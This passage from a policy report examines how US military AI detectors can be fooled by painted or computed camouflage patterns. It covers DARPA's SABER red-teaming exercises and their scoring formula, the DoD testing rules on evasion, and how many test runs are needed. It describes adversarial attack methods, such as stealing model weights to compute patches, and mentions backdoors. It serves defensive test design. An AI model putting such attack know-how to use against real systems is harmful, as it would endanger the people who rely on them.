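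The Secretary of Defense would have to name an official to receive the reports, look for patterns in them and issue alerts. That official would decide whether each case needs a response across the department, within one programme or only locally. For department-wide and programme-level cases, the official could coordinate retesting, repairs or limits on a system's use. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. Congress would get yearly figures through 2031.

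The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the programme the first of its kind but many of its details vague. The proposal does not specify whether the official would come from the cyber staff, the AI office or elsewhere. It also provides no test vehicles and no staff to look for new paint, so the programme would depend on units to notice misses on their own.

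One of its rules could discourage people from treating a case as serious. After a problem that needs a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. A commander might well prefer a drone that misses striped trucks to no drone, and would then have a reason to argue that the problem was local. The rule includes the words "if any", so if the plan contained no fixes, the Pentagon would have nothing to confirm and could keep using the system.

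A separate section of the same proposal would review who is responsible for the Pentagon's cybersecurity and name a single accountable official. That official would answer for the department's information networks, so the appointment would not settle who is responsible for attacks through the sensor alone. The review would cover the Chief Information Officer, two senior cyber policy posts and two cyber commands. The Secretary could add other offices, but the text does not name the AI office or anyone who works on camouflage.

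By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A later House text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on protecting weapons against cyberattack and a trial of automated data-security tools for AI systems. Neither would help the sergeant, whose drone has suffered no cyberattack and lost no data. A reporting programme with the subcommittee's definitions would at least give the sergeant an official to send the report to.

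## How such attacks are tested, and where tests are missing

The sergeant's unit learned about the striped trucks only after the drone had entered service. A test before delivery could have revealed the weakness. The Pentagon already tests its weapons against hackers and countermeasures such as decoys, but a test can reveal a weakness to paint only if it includes painted vehicles.

### What a cyber test examines

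Bastian (2025), in the DARPA slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, divides the Pentagon's cyber testing into six phases. Testers first establish the security requirements, then map the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could get in, cause an effect or take data out. Next they work with the developers to look for weaknesses, and they stage a first attack during development. Once the system is finished, they try to break into it with its owner's cooperation, and finally a red team attacks it as an enemy would.

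Cybersecurity testing of a drone would include scanning its software for known flaws, trying to take over the video link, and replacing the file of model weights with an altered one to see whether the drone refuses to load it. The rules for such tests are detailed and current. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which covers the test phases during development, took effect in February.

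The later phases test whether a unit equipped with the system can still support its missions under a realistic cyber threat, a demanding standard set out in procedures from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2014). That standard could expose a detector's weakness to paint, because a drone that misses its targets fails its mission. But the procedures describe an opponent who gets in through an exchange of data. A red team that followed them could spend two weeks attacking the drone's link and software while the drone searched a test range for plain green trucks. If the attacks failed and the drone found the trucks, it would pass. The result might be very different if the trucks were painted with stripes, but a team focused on intrusion would have no reason to test that.

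### What the National Academies advised in 2023

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study on testing AI for the US Air Force, recognized this gap early. It noted that an opponent could alter the environment to make a model misclassify an object "without going through the traditional attack surface". It warned that camouflage, concealment and deception remained possible even with strong cyber defences.

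Most of its advice nevertheless concerned access. The committee thought attacks would most likely come through a break-in, and recommended extending the Pentagon's "zero trust" strategy, which requires users and devices to continually prove their identity, to all of the Air Force's AI systems. These checks don't protect against stripes painted on a truck, because a verified camera will still record them. The committee's idea of "AI corruption" was broader, and its possible causes included physical attacks and even heavy rain or fog that distorts what a sensor records, so paint could presumably count too.

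The committee found that published attacks on AI mostly needed unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary protections on Air Force systems would probably prevent. But the same chapter says that attacks computed on an accessible model may transfer to the real target, so blocking access to the target model may not prevent an attack. The committee also found that researchers measured attacks and defences on benchmark collections that were inadequate for simulating operations, and that defences built for known attacks did not stop new ones. Finally, it found that nobody understood well how such attacks affect people and AI working together.

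The committee wanted red teams to study an opponent who never breaches the network and relies on camouflage and concealment. It also noted that ordinary testers can check only for threats a red team has already found, so the two groups would have to work closely together.

### The SABER exercises

According to DARPA, the red teams still did not exist two years later. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals for the research programme mentioned at the start, says the Pentagon has well-established guidelines and processes for operational cyber testing but that "the same cannot be said" for AI security. Bastian, who manages the programme, writes in the slides that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist". The slides say red teams lack adequate tools, tested tactics, a range where they can combine physical and computer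 attacks, and any guidelines under which the Pentagon could certify them.

SABER is a 24-month programme to build one such team as a model for others. The team is to attack two recently developed systems in separate exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Colour and thermal cameras |
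| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed on the way to a goal | Lower the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |
| Directions of approach | Predictable paths | Any direction |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline, and tries newly developed tools in the other three.

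The second exercise comes closest to the painted truck. The drone flies its mission without direct human control, and the red team can change what its cameras see. Those changes will have to work from every side, whereas a pattern beside a road only has to work on a vehicle coming along the road. In the first exercise, the red team can succeed without making the vehicle crash or get lost. If the vehicle mistook a printed pattern for an obstacle and braked, the drop in its average speed would count as a success.

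The red team may use physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare, alone or together, as long as the attack works through the AI. It may steal a model's weights to compute a better patch, for example, but may not take over the vehicle's steering directly. DARPA suggests a glare-resistant printing material with accurate colours as one possible physical contribution, which would address two of the losses that researchers found in field trials.

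This breadth makes the exercises realistic, but it could make their results hard to apply to attacks that use only paint. If the team breaks into a computer, copies the weights and then prints a patch, the drone's failure shows the combined effect of the break-in and the patch. The team would need a separate run, with a patch designed without inside access, to show what a truck crew could do.

The call for proposals rules out giving the red team advance access, such as passwords, backdoors on the sensors or the model's weights. But according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will get some general information about each system, and the organizers will vary how much it knows, from white-box through gray-box and black-box to "hidden-box" access, the most restricted level. Comparing these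 levels could be one of SABER's most useful results. RAND used tiny edited photographs to measure the value of keeping a model secret, and these exercises could measure it on a moving vehicle outdoors.

According to the same answers, the red team has to consider effects on several sensors. The organizers will experiment with how noticeable an attack is, and will judge the team partly by how its attacks affect the decisions of a human who supervises the system. The programme does not include improving the vehicles or drones, though their makers will hear what the red team learned.

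### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a single number:

ARTE = 1 / (θP · P + θT · T + θC · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to one, and the organizers may change them between exercises. DARPA expects the score to rise above the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

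In the following invented example, the drone completes 90 percent of its missions when nobody attacks it. Performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have 0.25 each.

| Attack | Missions completed | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Printed pattern, slow and expensive to make | 45% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| Printed pattern, quick and cheap to make | 45% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.08 |
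| Break-in that alters the weights | 9% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.11 |

The break-in almost disables the drone but scores little better than doing nothing, because it takes too long and costs too much. The cheap pattern scores much higher. This scoring suits a programme meant to find out which attacks an enemy would actually use, and it favours methods like paint.

But the score can also rise when the danger to the drone stays the same. Between the expensive pattern and the cheap one, it rises by 40 percent, enough to meet DARPA's final target, although the drone completes the same number of missions either way. A commander deciding whether to rely on the drone needs the three numbers separately, especially P.

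### Contracts, and no public results yet

DARPA has awarded at least three contracts for SABER. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract covering physical, computational and electronic attacks. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on 1 February 2026, according to BidPulsar's copy of the award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests.

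If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. DARPA has not published the actual dates, and by early December 2026 no results from either exercise were public. The results may stay unpublished, because people need a secret clearance to attend the exercises and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish.

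SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the Pentagon's operational test office, U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency among SABER's partners. The test office could turn SABER's methods into routine tests, since it already oversees the operational testing of major weapons.

### A rule that already requires evasion tests

That office had issued a relevant rule before DARPA announced SABER. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons have the intended effect. For AI systems, the manual requires this testing to "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the additional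 ways to attack a system through its data, model and sensing.

The manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to "manipulate or deceive AI systems" so that they fail at their task or give inaccurate results, and lists fooling automated detection systems as one purpose. The definition doesn't mention access, networks or altered files. Painting a truck to fool a drone's detector therefore counts as evasion, and testers don't need to decide whether the paint violates the drone's integrity.

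A rule does therefore require such a test, but it doesn't say whether testers must make a physical pattern, how much the simulated attacker should know, how many times to try, or what result counts as a pass. A test team could edit some stored images, run them through the model and report that it had tested evasion.

The requirement also appears only in the paragraph on live-fire testing. The paragraph on operational testing gives "minimizing vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace" as its example of security, so a tester following it would focus on the network. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It covers an ordinary detector, but might not cover a vehicle that learned to drive this way.

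Other parts of the manual would help a tester who wanted to go further. Testers must keep a dataset that developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Programme managers must decide in advance which events after delivery will trigger new tests. Test plans must list the measures that testers will repeat as sensors, data and threats change.

DARPA's complaint is mostly about the ability to carry out such tests, so it can be true even though the manual calls for testing evasion. Those tests require a range, a red team and a method for printing patterns that survive sunlight, which the manual doesn't provide. Outsiders can't easily check how much testing the Pentagon has done, because it restricts access to many test reports on weapons.

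### What Directive 3000.09 says about opponents

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has mentioned opponents since it first appeared in 2012. That version required testing to ensure that such weapons would work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An adaptive adversary can choose paint to fool a sensor, unlike fog, which occurs naturally. FAS, an American research group, quoted the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which included enemy cyberattacks and other enemy action.

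The current version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* dates from January 2023. As quoted by the National Academies, it requires the operational test office to evaluate whether weapons on its oversight list have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The wording easily covers painted trucks, but a test with only jamming and hacking might also satisfy it. A reconnaissance drone that only sends pictures would presumably fall outside the directive, even if its detector helped choose what another weapon struck.

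This policy is changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including one that "compresses" testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as pending. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A yearly review could help if it brought new kinds of camouflage into the tests, but if testing were shortened, testers would probably first cut slow, expensive work such as painting trucks and flying over them repeatedly.

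### Testing against an opponent's countermeasures

A test could also include paint meant to fool machine vision, even if no one mentions AI. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance for the Pentagon's large purchases, says that test plans should explain how a system will demonstrate its performance against threats and their countermeasures, which come from a document that an intelligence agency has validated. Cyber testing has its own entry in the plan. If intelligence staff put trucks painted with stripes in the threat document, testers would have to deal with them as they would with smoke or decoys.

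This may be the simplest way to get paint into a test, but it depends on threat documents, which change much more slowly than paint. The Russian stripes became known at the end of May 2026. A threat document validated that spring could not have included them, and crews might have changed the pattern by the time a new edition did. A document that described the method, "unusual or computed paint on vehicles", would stay valid longer than one that described particular stripes, but testers would then have to choose the patterns themselves.

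The Pentagon also has specialists for such work at its Center for Countermeasures. Under its charter, *DoDI 5129.47* (2015), the center tests US weapons, sensors and related components against countermeasures, and tests ways to overcome those countermeasures. The charter singles out precision-guided weapons, whose seekers an enemy may try to distract or blind. A drone that uses a camera and a detector to dive onto a truck has much in common with such a weapon.

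The Center would be a natural place to test computed patterns. Its charter isn't limited to attacks that break into a computer, and testing seekers against decoys already requires instrumented ranges and realistic targets. The testers would still have to learn how to compute a pattern against a model, or a cyber or AI team could compute it for them. Public documents don't show whether the Center has tried this.

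In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, which oversees the Center for Countermeasures, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services' own test agencies conduct most operational tests, so the order did not stop them. But the central office reviews the plans of the programmes it oversees and approves exceptions to the AI manual. Because the manual's rule is vague, how realistic a test is depends heavily on whether a reviewer notices that "evasion" in a test plan means a few edited images and asks for a test on a real truck. A smaller staff has less time for such checks. The effect on the Center for Countermeasures is not publicly known.

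### What a sound test would include

A good test of the drone would use full-size vehicles outdoors, because results on edited images have been poor predictors of how patterns perform once printed. It would also need several kinds of vehicle, because the drone's failure to detect a truck is hard to interpret without results for other vehicles.

| Vehicle on the range | What it would show |
|---|---|
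| Plain green truck | How often the drone misses a truck anyway |
| Truck in a random pattern of the same colours | How much any strange paint achieves |
| Truck under a net or branches | Whether a computed pattern is better than cheap methods |
| Truck with a pattern computed against a public detector | What an opponent without the model could do |
| Truck with a pattern computed against the drone's own weights | What an opponent who had captured a drone could do |
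| Dummy truck and civilian lorry | How often the drone reports the wrong thing |

Comparing how well the two computed patterns work would show how much the drone's owner gains by keeping the model secret. If they work equally well, encrypting the weights offers little protection against painted patterns.

Each run should be a complete search, from when the drone enters the area until it reports the truck or leaves. The testers would choose the direction, height and time of day at random from the range they expect in use. They could count a run as a failure if the drone left without reporting the truck. Some runs should include an operator who hasn't been told about the paint, and the testers should count separately what the software marked and what the operator noticed. Comparing the counts would begin to address the National Academies' third finding and show whether the operator notices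 the trucks that the detector misses or overlooks them too.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the army will accept the drone only if it fails to report a truck with a given pattern in fewer than 5 percent of runs. The formula behind the bound for the model cars also gives the number of runs, n. A drone that fails in exactly 5 percent of runs should have no more than a 5 percent chance of getting through them all by luck:

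0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

Testers need 59 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent at the same confidence level.

The 59-run test can also reject good drones. A drone that fails in only 1 percent of runs has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 59 runs and being rejected. Testers can reduce this risk by planning more runs and allowing some failures. If they allow one failure, they need 93 runs, and the same drone passes 76 percent of the time. If they allow two, they need 124 runs. They have to choose the number before they start, because adding runs whenever the drone fails would make it easier for a bad drone to pass.

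Testing whether paint makes the drone perform worse requires a different calculation. If the drone misses plain trucks in 10 percent of runs and painted ones in 30 percent, testers need about 62 runs with each kind of truck to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The runs must also be independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. 59 flights on one sunny morning provide little evidence about dusk or rain, because they all share the same light. Each pattern also needs its own 59 runs. For the six kinds of vehicle in the table, that would make 354 runs, or 59 hours of flying at ten minutes a run. Those runs would fit into a busy week on a test range, but repeating them in three kinds of weather and two seasons would not.

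Simulation can help testers choose the conditions for real flights. They could run thousands of simulated approaches, find the angles and light in which the detector does worst, and fly in those conditions. A failure rate from conditions chosen for their difficulty would not apply to average use, so testers would have to report those flights separately from flights in typical conditions.

### Testing again after retraining

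A detector's old test results no longer apply once it has been retrained. Bayer and colleagues found that detectors trained only on the newest patches became worse at resisting earlier ones, so a new test has to include old patterns and plain trucks as well as the paint that prompted the retraining.

If the makers update the model every month, nobody will fly 354 runs each time. A practical compromise is to keep the video from the first test and run every new version on it, which would take hours instead of days. The developers must not train on this video, because the new version may then do well only by having memorized it. The Department of Defense manual already requires testers to hold back data in this way.

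Recorded video can't show how the drone would have flown if the new model had marked the truck earlier or later. It also contains only patterns computed against older versions of the model, whereas an opponent who captured an updated drone could compute a pattern against the new version. The testers would therefore still need to paint trucks and fly the drone from time to time, particularly after changing the camera or redesigning the model.

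### The pattern that nobody tried

The result applies only to the patterns the testers used, however many runs they fly. A detector that found every truck with pattern A but missed every truck with pattern B would pass a test of 59 or 59,000 runs using only A, and an opponent who painted B would defeat it every time. The calculation estimates how often the drone will fail against trucks like those in the test, but an opponent can use trucks that look different.

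Even a test of many patterns can underestimate how often an opponent could make the drone fail. Suppose the testers have a large collection of designs, of which one in a hundred always hides a truck and the rest never do. They pick 59 at random and fly one run with each. There is a 55 percent chance that none of the 59 hides the truck and the testers report a failure rate below 5 percent. That figure is correct for the collection, since the drone fails with only 1 percent of the designs. But an opponent who finds a design that works will put it on every truck, and the failure rate in the field will be 100 percent.

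Backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a particular trigger, pose the same problem for testers. The National Academies concluded that nobody can test all possible triggers and recommended monitoring the system in use. Certified defences avoid the need to test every possible pattern for some small patches, but not for paint over a whole truck.

Testers can say something useful about untried patterns if they record how hard they searched for one that works. It is much more informative to know that a skilled team with the drone's model weights, three months and $200,000 found no paint that worked than to know that the drone passed 59 runs with last year's stripes. SABER's measures of time and cost could provide this information. An opponent with more time or a better idea might still succeed, and the result would become less reliable as methods of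 computing patterns improved, so it would need a date and a description of the team.
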